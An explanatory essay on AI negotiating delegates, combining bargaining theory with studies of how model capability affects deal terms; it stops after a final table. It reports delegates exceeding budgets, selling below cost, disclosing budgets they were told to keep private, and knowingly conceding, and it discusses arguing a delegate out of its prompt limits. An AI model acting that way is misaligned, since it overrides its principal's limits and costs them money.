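# Capability gaps between negotiating AI delegates and the exploitation of weaker models

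## Delegates, mandates and the value of commitment

A negotiating delegate is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that bargains for a person or firm and can accept or refuse terms on its own. Companies already use delegates to settle supplier contracts, and AI developers are preparing versions for consumers. When both sides of a deal use delegates, one may be more capable than the other. In a bicycle sale, for example, a more capable delegate may get the seller a better price, and may even persuade the buyer's delegate to pay more than the buyer allowed. The difference in ability may also hardly matter, because the price may depend instead on which side can wait longer or which side visibly cannot change its offer.

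Economists studied bargaining through representatives long before language models existed. Their vocabulary carries over with little change.

### The parties and what they divide

The seller and the buyer are the principals, the people or firms the delegates negotiate for. Each delegate's counterpart is the party or delegate on the other side. Suppose the bicycle costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. These are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The $40 gap between them is the surplus, and a deal at any price from $60 to $100 divides it. At $80 each side gains $20, while at $90 the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10.

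The equal split at $80 is a convenient neutral point, and some engineers have built it into software. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the seller's side submits a private floor, the buyer's side submits a private ceiling, and a fixed program picks the price that maximises the product of the two gains. With a floor of $60 and a ceiling of $100, that product is (100 − p)(p − 60), which peaks at 400 when the price p is $80 and falls to 300 at $90. This is the simplest case of the Nash bargaining solution. The language models in the demonstration gather information but never choose a number, so a capability gap, meaning a difference in general ability between the two delegates, cannot affect how the program sets the price. Most proposals for AI bargaining have the models negotiate the price themselves.

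A delegate's mandate is the set of goals and limits that its principal gives it. Xie (2026) gives typical examples in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*: a seller may limit discounts, require a revenue target or forbid the use of certain data, while a buyer may set a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus. Walmart plans to let shoppers give an AI agent a spending limit or require their own approval for each purchase, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, though these agents shop and do not haggle.

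"Mandate" also has a legal meaning. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* notes that French law has regulated the *mandat* since 1804 and that a person acting under one cannot act outside its limits. An AI system is not a legal person, and the legal status of a deal that exceeds the system's instructions is unsettled. Clubic relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has studied having users sign a document stating their agent's task and the rules it must follow. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* relays the same report and adds that Anthropic declined to comment.

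Mandates differ in how firmly they hold. Xie assumes that machines enforce them, as when payment software rejects any sum above the cap, whatever the counterpart writes. In many current systems the mandate is only text. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes how the prompt, the written instructions a firm gives the model, serves as the agent's mandate. Such a mandate holds only as long as the model keeps following it throughout the conversation.

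A principal can therefore do badly in two ways. If the buyer's delegate has a ceiling of $100 and pays $95, the buyer does poorly but still gains $5, and the delegate stays within its mandate. If the delegate pays $110, it breaches the mandate and leaves the buyer $10 worse off than with no deal. Exploitation here means gaining from a mistake or breach of the second kind, while winning a larger share within both mandates is ordinary hard bargaining.

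Delegates already negotiate in procurement, though much of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding deals with suppliers. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) attributes the Walmart claim to the website of Pactum, which makes the software. In 2023 Pactum said it had closed deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached, at an average saving of 3%, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals*. Mary Lacity, a University of Arkansas professor who studied that deployment, told the newspaper that the system would only generate options the buyer finds acceptable.

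Cognizant, by contrast, writes that people do not yet trust agents to negotiate binding prices. The two accounts are compatible if the binding deals come from systems like those Lacity describes, which choose among terms a buyer has approved in advance. Consumer uses are more tentative. In *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a Business Times columnist describes a Meta assistant that offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. Marketplaces with a delegate on each side exist as trials, such as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models traded employees' belongings.

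### A delegate that cannot concede

If both sides know that the bicycle costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer, those numbers do not determine the price. If they had to, the buyer would pay $90 and the seller would accept $70. Each acts on a guess about what the other will accept, knowing that the other is guessing too. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) concluded that the price depends on tactics, above all on voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some of one's own freedom to choose.

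His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is the limit does little, since the seller has good reason to doubt it. The buyer can instead make the claim true. One way is to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Another is to send an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The seller can then take $16,000 or lose the sale.

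The same tactic works for the seller of the bicycle. Suppose the seller's delegate has a mandate to refuse anything below $90, and the buyer believes that the delegate cannot depart from it. The buyer can then gain either $10 or nothing, so the buyer pays $90. The seller's true reservation price is still $60, but the delegate negotiates as if it were $90. The seller gains $30 instead of the $20 from an equal split. The extra $10 is the commitment value of the delegate, the part of the principal's gain that exists because the counterpart expects the delegate to hold to its mandate.

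On this account, bargaining power does not necessarily depend on ability. Schelling objected to the phrase "bargaining skill" because it implies that the more intelligent party or the better debater has the advantage. Such qualities, he wrote, "are by no means universal advantages" and often work against the party that has them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the 1960 book that reprints the essay, Schelling (1980) also questions the common advice to pick good negotiators and give them complete flexibility, since a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". A firm that buys the most capable model available and tells it to use its judgement is following the advice he questioned.

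Schelling attached several conditions to the tactic, and each has a counterpart in AI bargaining. The other side must be able to see the commitment. A buyer who cannot read the seller's prompt sees only a message that $90 is final, which a delegate with full authority to accept $65 could also send. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the house seller could offer the holder of the bet a small payment to cancel it, so the bet only moves the negotiation to a different person. Similarly, a buyer who can reach the bicycle's owner can bargain with the owner instead of the delegate, and an owner who can rewrite the prompt in a minute has not given up much freedom.

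Schelling saw a second use for agents, which depends on their having incentives of their own. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a motorist settling an accident claim can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. An agent's incentives can also weaken the principal's position. Schelling noted that agents are sometimes rewarded more for reaching an agreement at all than for reaching one on good terms. A model whose training left it inclined to close deals would be that kind of agent, and would be bad at holding to a $90 floor.

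The most direct threat to a commitment is argument. Schelling called this casuistry. A negotiator may undo an opponent's commitment by showing him that he is not really committed or has miscalculated his commitment. Human negotiators do this by finding an ambiguity in the other side's principles. With a language model, the target is the prompt. The buyer's side might argue that the owner surely meant $90 for a bicycle in perfect condition, or that a quick sale at $80 serves the owner's real purpose. If the seller's delegate accepts such an argument, the price returns to $80 and the gain from the commitment is lost. The buyer will also refuse to pay $90 if he only expects the argument to work.

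How firm a delegate needs to be depends on what the buyer could lose by testing it. Let q be the buyer's estimate of the probability that the delegate holds at $90, and suppose that it otherwise settles at $80 when pressed. If pressing a firm delegate ends the talks, the buyer compares a sure gain of $10 with an average gain of $20(1 − q), and pays $90 only when q is at least one half. If the $90 offer stays open after a failed attempt, the buyer loses nothing by pressing and should always try. The seller then collects $90 with probability q and $80 otherwise, so the average gain over the equal split falls from $10 to $10q. The second case is more worrying for the seller because a software delegate can send another message with almost no effort. This calculation takes q as given, but q could be the same against every counterpart (absolute robustness) or fall as the counterpart becomes more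 capable than the delegate (relative robustness).

Even a commitment that holds can prevent a deal. If the buyer's delegate has an equally rigid ceiling of $70, no price satisfies both mandates and the whole $40 is lost. Schelling thought that the first firm offer wins where binding commitments are freely available, but that slow communication can let both sides commit before either learns of the other's move. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) formalizes this idea. In its model, players can commit because they lose something by conceding, and their ability to commit depends on what each player demands. As that loss becomes very large, the model predicts the Kalai bargaining solution, which divides the gains in fixed proportions. So when both sides can commit, neither necessarily gets nearly everything.

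### Patience and the price

Schelling's tactic settles the price by removing options. The other classic answer leaves both parties free to concede and depends on how much they lose by waiting. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two players dividing a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They continue to alternate with no fixed end. Each player has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a share received one round later is worth δ times as much as the same share now. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

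The proposer has to offer just enough that the other player does not prefer to wait. Let x be the share the first player gets when proposing, and y the share the second player gets when proposing. The first player must leave the second δ₂y, the present value of waiting a round and then proposing, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

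x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

For the bicycle, x is the seller's share of the $40 surplus if the seller's side proposes first.

| Seller's δ₁ | Buyer's δ₂ | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | $81.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | $88.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | $74.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 56% | $82.22 |

With equal patience, the two sides split the surplus almost evenly, and the seller gets slightly more than half because it proposes first. A modest difference in patience moves the price much further. When the seller's factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8, the seller takes about 71% of the surplus, nearly as much as it would have gotten with the $90 floor. Going first matters less. If the buyer opened instead, with the same two factors, the seller would still get about 64%, at a price of $85.71.

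Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs a player a fixed sum, and the result is more extreme. If the first proposer's cost per round is even slightly lower than the other player's, the first proposer takes the whole pie. If it is higher, the first proposer gets only a share equal to the other player's cost for one round.

The formula is best treated as a benchmark, because it assumes that both players reason perfectly and know each other's preferences. It contains no term for intelligence, and under its assumptions the players agree in the first round. A capability gap can matter only where real delegates depart from those assumptions, for instance by misjudging how long the other side will hold out. People depart from them too. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness influenced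 the outcome alongside rational calculation.

It also depends on the rules of the game. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share claimed. As that cost approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows without limit, the advantage passes to the player who moves second. With both factors at 0.9, the first proposer's share drops from 53% to 47%, which puts the bicycle's price at about $78.95.

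In Rubinstein's model, δ measures a player's own patience. Liang and Xu observe that using an AI delegate separates the principal's economic patience, which is the real cost of delay, from the delegate's strategic patience, which is the discount factor the principal writes into the prompt. Suppose the seller and the buyer both have a true factor of 0.8, which gives a price of $82.22. If the seller tells the delegate to bargain as though its factor were 0.9, and the buyer's side believes this, the predicted price rises to $88.57. The seller would gain $6.35 without using a better model. As with the $90 floor, the gain depends on the buyer's belief, because a buyer who suspects that the seller is really in a hurry has reason to wait for the delegate to give way.

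## Evidence that stronger models get better terms

Language models have to find a price by talking, whereas the players in Rubinstein's model work out the right division and agree on it at once. A language model can open too low, concede too early or reveal a limit it should have kept private, and a more capable model could gain from any of these mistakes. Three studies have tested this by varying which models bargain. One simulated both sides of the market, and Anthropic ran the other two with its own employees as principals. The choice of model affected the terms in all three.

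### A simulated market with nine models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. They collected each product's retail price and, because wholesale costs are rarely public, asked GPT-4o to estimate the seller's cost. For a Toyota Camry, the retail price was $26,995 and the estimated cost was $21,596.

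Both delegates saw the retail price, but only the seller's delegate saw the cost. The seller's delegate was instructed to get the highest price it could and never sell below cost. The buyer's delegate was given a budget and instructed to get the lowest price it could and never exceed that budget. Only the prompts enforced these limits.

Each pair of models bargained over each product five times, with a different budget each time. For the Camry, the budgets would be $32,394 (20% above retail), $26,995 (retail), $24,296 (halfway between retail and cost), $21,596 (cost) and $17,277 (20% below cost). At the lowest budget no price satisfies both mandates, so the only correct result is no deal. The buyer's delegate opened, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o extracted the latest price from each exchange and classified the buyer as accepting, rejecting or continuing.

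Nine models took part: five from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over a sample of 50 products, for about 20,000 negotiations in total.

The main measure is the price reduction rate, the discount from the retail price as a share of that price:

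price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

If the delegates settle on $25,000 for the Camry, the rate is $1,995 / $26,995, or 7.4%. A higher rate is better for the buyer and worse for the seller, so it can be used to rank models in both roles. The rate is a share of the full price, not of the surplus, so a seller who gives a 20% discount on the Camry gives up the entire margin.

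OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came next, and GPT-3.5 did worst across the two roles. Zhu and colleagues combined each model's buying discounts, selling discounts and total selling profit into one score, then compared it with published benchmarks to see how closely it followed general ability. The score's correlation was 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 0.87 with a mathematics benchmark and 0.80 with a science benchmark, but only 0.53 with the number of parameters. The researchers attribute the weaker correlation partly to GPT-3.5, which is large but old, and partly to GPT-4o-mini, whose size outsiders have had to estimate.

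The correlations are imprecise because they are based on at most nine models. The newer models in the set also tended to be better at everything, so the benchmarks cannot show which ability helps in a negotiation.

A second experiment partly avoids this difficulty by comparing models from one family. Six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, bargained with one another and then with DeepSeek-R1. In both settings, the larger models obtained bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The six models share a developer and a generation, so differences in style are less likely to explain these results than the gap between o3 and GPT-3.5. The experiment is therefore the study's best evidence that the capability gap itself affects the price.

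### Why the seller's model mattered more

A better model helped sellers much more than buyers. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

The set-up may partly explain this. Both sides could see the retail price, so a capable seller could stay close to it, while a capable buyer had to guess how far below it the seller could go. And if GPT-3.5 gives every buyer large discounts, a better buyer can gain little more from it.

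Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much the weaker side loses in a mismatch. They took 39 cases in which all seven pairings they compared reached a deal. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1 negotiating against itself, and they then replaced R1 on one side with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | Average discount when it buys from R1 | Average discount when it sells to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (R1 on both sides) | 6.1% | 6.1% |
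| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |

The weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more in total than the baseline, and the weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less. These percentages sound small because total payments include the product's cost, which the delegates were not really bargaining over. If the average discounts applied to the Camry, two R1 delegates would settle at about $25,350, saving the buyer $1,650 and earning the seller $3,750 above cost. A GPT-3.5 buyer would save about $810, half as much, and a GPT-3.5 seller would make about $720 above cost, four fifths less.

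Higher prices did not always mean more profit, because some models that held out for them closed fewer deals. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but made too few sales to benefit from it. The top bargainer, o3, also closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest total profits, 13.3 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models made many sales at thin margins. A firm choosing a seller's delegate from these nine models would therefore not want the one that gives the smallest discounts. The profit totals add together dollars from phones and houses, so they mostly reflect how each model sold real estate. The average payment in the 39 matched cases was about $1.4 million.

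### Breaches, overpayment and stalled talks

Some of the delegates broke their mandates. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which each model paid more than its budget as a buyer or accepted less than cost as a seller. The last column shows whether the model ever paid more than the retail price when it had money to spare.

| Model | Exceeded budget | Sold below cost | Paid above retail |
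|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% | Yes |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% | No |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% | Yes |

The three weakest bargainers breached their mandates most often. Among the other six, bargaining strength and obedience do not line up. As a buyer, o3 exceeded its budget about five times as often as DeepSeek-V3 did. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest rate of all, though this may be because it closed few deals and so had fewer chances to overspend. (The paper's prose puts GPT-3.5 above 10%, but its overall table gives 6.25%.)

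Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, as it was at the three lowest of the five budget levels. Qwen2.5-7B's overall rate implies that it overspent in nearly 20% of negotiations at those three levels. Most sellers sold below cost more often when the buyer's budget was below cost. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those cases, and even o4-mini, which never sold at a loss at any other budget, sometimes did at this one. A delegate with no acceptable deal available has to end the talks, but the weaker models often accepted a forbidden deal instead.

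These rates show that Qwen2.5-7B does not reliably keep to its mandate. Because they average over all counterparts, they don't show whether it breaks its mandate more often against o3 than against another weak model.

Overpayment usually began when a buyer revealed its budget. Sellers asked for the budget early in the conversation, and many buyers answered, although they had been told to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price near the budget, even if that was above the listed retail price, and the buyer accepted. A delegate with a $32,394 budget for the Camry could pay $30,000 without breaching its mandate and still waste $3,000 of its principal's money.

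Other negotiations ran to the 30-round limit without a deal or a refusal. This usually happened because weak buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum.

Generous budgets seemed to make buyers less demanding even when they did not overpay. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that delegates with plenty of money tend to accept the first affordable price. Part of this difference may come from the study's design, because a buyer that stays within a budget of $24,296 can only buy the Camry at a discount of at least 10%, however badly it bargains.

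The researchers also combined the four kinds of failure (mandate breaches on either side, overpayment and deadlock) into an index. Across six models, the index had a correlation of −0.67 with bargaining strength, so better bargainers tended to fail less.

The study is good early evidence that large gaps in ability affect prices, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice. A model estimated the sellers' costs, each role had one basic prompt, and the averages are reported without margins of error. The biggest differences also involve GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2025. A firm choosing between two current models faces a smaller gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

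### Real belongings, with the model chosen by chance

Anthropic tested such a gap in Project Deal, using two models of the same generation. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. The answers went into the delegate's prompt. The delegates then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack. Employees could not intervene or approve a deal.

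Four copies of this market ran at the same time. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, meaning employees exchanged the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after answering a survey.

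If employees had chosen their own models, the Opus users might also have owned better things or set their prices more carefully. Assigning the models at random addresses this problem. The table shows the advantage of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
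| Deals completed per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Sale price, for 44 items that both models sold | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus sells, all transactions | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus buys, all transactions | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The estimate of 2.07 extra deals comes from comparing each person's results across the two mixed markets. The person's belongings, prices and instructions are the same in both, so differences in results come from the change of model and chance.

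The $3.64 figure comes from items that sold in both mixed markets, once through an Opus delegate and once through a Haiku delegate. For example, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. The Opus delegate asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up. The Haiku delegate asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

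The last two estimates come from a regression on all 782 transactions in the four markets. Because 161 items sold at least twice, the regression can compare prices for the same item. It also separates the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. This method is one reason the estimated seller's advantage falls from $3.64 to $2.68.

The median item sold for $12 and the mean price was about $20, so each of these effects is roughly a fifth of the median price or an eighth of the mean. Both estimates are uncertain, and the p-value for the seller's advantage implies a plausible range of roughly $0.30 to $5.10. A few expensive items may also account for much of that advantage. Across 44 items, an average gain of $3.64 adds up to $160, and a single gap as large as the ruby's would make up $30 of that.

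A stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally here, unlike in the simulated market, possibly because Project Deal had no published retail price for a seller to defend. By these estimates, a better model helps its principal when the counterpart has a worse one, but the two effects nearly cancel when both sides upgrade. If both switched from Haiku to Opus, the expected price would rise by only $0.23.

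### The same item or a different one

Anthropic's regression estimates that having a Haiku delegate instead of an Opus one cost a buyer $2.45 per purchase. The raw averages Anthropic also reports seem to overstate this cost. Opus delegates sold at an average price of $24.18 to Haiku delegates and $18.63 to other Opus delegates, a difference of $5.55, which is more than twice the regression estimate.

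The raw averages are weaker evidence than the item-level estimates because they compare different goods. The deals between Opus sellers and Haiku buyers may have included more bicycles and fewer bags of ping-pong balls, and prices in the market varied enough for this to matter. If one group of ten deals includes a $65 bicycle where another has a $12 item, and the other nine prices are the same, the first group's average is $5.30 higher even though nobody bargained any better. The item-level estimates remove this source of error because they compare prices for the same item.

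Random assignment determined which model each participant had, but not which offers became deals. As Anthropic points out, the estimates may overstate the effect on price if Opus delegates were better at finding promising opportunities. The 44-item comparison also includes only items that both models sold, so it leaves out everything Haiku failed to sell. For a principal, finding a keener buyer is as useful as arguing well with the first one. But this means the $2.68 measures skill in a market with many possible partners, and it may be a poor guide to a negotiation between two parties who have no one else to deal with.

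The count of deals avoids this problem, since every participant has a count whether or not a given item sold. But all the delegates in a market compete for the same buyers and goods, so an Opus user's extra sale may be one that a Haiku user would otherwise have made. The estimate therefore shows who gets the deals in a mixed market, and does not imply that giving everyone Opus would produce two more deals per person. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly less than a quarter of the 782 transactions, which gives no sign that better models increased trade overall.

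The result has other limits. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues, and one asked for a delegate that would seem nice rather than haggle. Most of the sums were small, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. A company that pays for a delegate and tunes it to win might open a larger gap, or might defend its own side better. Both models were also versions of Claude. With only one model at each level, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from general ability and how much from the way Anthropic trained each model to deal with other people. Anthropic sells both models, and the result favours the more expensive one, although Anthropic also published its data and its null results.

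### What aggressive instructions changed

Principals can try to improve their terms by changing the instructions instead of the model. Some participants in Project Deal did this, including one who told Claude to bargain hard and open with low offers. Anthropic had Claude identify from the interviews which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

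Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the price advantage shrank to $0.95 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.778). Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than the instructions.

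The evidence for that comparison is weaker than the evidence that the model mattered. Participants chose their own instructions, so aggressive sellers may differ from friendly ones in many other ways. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out useful effects. The buyer results are compatible with aggressive instructions saving about $3 per item, which is more than the estimated benefit of Opus. The estimated effects on the chance of selling an item are close, at 5.2 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 6.6 for Opus, and neither is statistically significant. Anthropic notes some tension between its results and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

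Sellers who set higher asking prices as part of their delegate's mandate received more money, but this may be because they owned better things. It is also possible that a number in the prompt changes a delegate's terms when an instruction to be tough does not. That would fit Schelling's view that a negotiator's limits matter more than how the negotiator argues.

### Whether principals noticed

Most participants with a weaker delegate gave little sign of minding. After the markets closed, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the deals, without revealing which model had made them. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus delegates averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku delegates 4.06. These averages could hide lopsided deals, since deals favoring opposite parties would cancel out. Satisfaction ratings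 don't have this problem, and Opus users were only 0.217 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.378).

Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their delegates had made for them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. This result is compatible with no preference (p = 0.345), but also with a real preference for Opus. With 28 people, the result would have been significant only if at least 20 had ranked the Opus bundle higher.

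Anthropic infers that people with worse delegates may not realise they are losing. The survey supports this for small losses, but it may also show that price was a minor part of what people wanted. Someone who gets a book they like for $14 can reasonably prefer that to an unwanted lamp for $10. A principal in an ordinary market would be even less likely to notice a loss, because nobody would show them what another model had obtained for the same item.

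### A book swap, rerun with different models

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their delegates then pitched and traded the books. The participants also ranked ten books by interest, so the researchers could judge without relying on prices how well a delegate represented its principal.

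After a conversation of about five minutes, the delegate's ranking matched its principal's on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical delegate got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic found that the delegates traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. This limits how much bargaining skill can help a principal. A delegate that has its principal's preferences in the wrong order may negotiate expertly for a book the principal will never read. Similarly, in Project Deal, one delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

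The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected a delegate's results more than the instructions did. The reruns provide better evidence about instructions than Project Deal does, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves instead of comparing people who had made different requests. Repetition also averages out the luck of individual conversations. But it does not broaden the sample of people, because the delegates always represent employees of the same company and trade the books those employees brought.

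Delegates told to be ruthless did slightly better in the book market, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The model could still matter more than the instructions, but this result suggests that Project Deal may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from tough instructions.

Some of the more cooperative delegates knowingly made concessions, as 凤凰网 also reports. They accepted books lower on their lists so that every delegate could bring one home. The principals may have wanted this in a swap meant to give everyone a summer read. A delegate that did the same in a supplier negotiation would be giving away its principal's money by choice, not because it had been outwitted.

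## Why general capability does not always decide who gets more

A delegate inclined to make concessions, like some of those in Anthropic's book swap, might still make them if it ran on a more capable model. "Stronger" can therefore mean several things in a negotiation, and a model that is stronger in one sense is not always stronger in the others. Benchmarks measure general ability. A model can also be skilled at creating value, by finding terms that increase the surplus, or at claiming value, by getting a larger share of it. Each model also has a bargaining profile, a stable tendency to claim or concede. This profile may not match its general ability and may depend on whether the model is buying or selling.

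The bicycle sale leaves no room to create value, because price is the only term. Suppose the seller also owns a spare lock, worth $5 to her and $25 to the buyer. Adding it to the deal raises the surplus from $40 to $60. A delegate that suggests the lock creates $20 of value, but the price still determines how much of it each side gets.

Liang and Xu studied contracts with two terms, a quantity and a payment, which let them measure creating value and claiming it separately. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen.

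### What capability adds to the surplus

In the experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop buys it to resell for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, the two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If they reach no deal, both get nothing.

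The order quantity sets the size of the surplus. An unsold unit and a missed sale each cost $30, so the best order equals average demand. When demand is high, an order of 80 units creates an expected surplus of about $2,160, while an order of 60, halfway between the two levels of demand, creates only about $1,795. The payment divides the surplus. For example, a payment of $3,480 for the 80 units gives each side half.

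Liang and Xu used a bargaining model by Feng, Lai and Lu (2015) to calculate what perfectly rational players would do, as a benchmark. These players would create essentially all of the possible surplus and settle in 1.25 rounds on average. In the main experiment, each language model negotiated 240 times against a copy of itself.

| Tier | Models | Share of possible surplus created | Same, after the cost of delay | Average rounds | Loss-making contracts |
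|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

More capable models created more value, mostly because they chose better quantities and always reached a deal. But they also took longer, and their advantage disappeared once Liang and Xu applied the discount factors written into the prompts. Qwen3-Max created 98.7% of the possible surplus, but only 50.8% remained after discounting because it took 3.75 rounds on average. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, so few firms would lose this much in practice. The discounted figures matter more where a person has to approve each round.

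Models within a tier also differ widely. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, created 98.7% of the surplus, about as much as the flagships, while GPT-4o-mini created 84.6%. The study's experimental factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in efficiency, and model tier accounted for 66% of that explained portion.

The last column of the table shows how often negotiations ended in a contract on which one side expected to lose money. Accepting such a contract violated the instructions in the delegate's prompt. This happened in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's and 2.9% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only models in the study without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. They were also the oldest, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

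In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. To work out its expected earnings, the buyer had to account for uncertain demand. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its costs, which it could have avoided by multiplying the quantity by 30 to find those costs.

### A larger and a smaller model from one vendor

These results offer little evidence about who gets more, because both sides used the same model. Liang and Xu created a capability gap by pairing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini and testing each model in both roles. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

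| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

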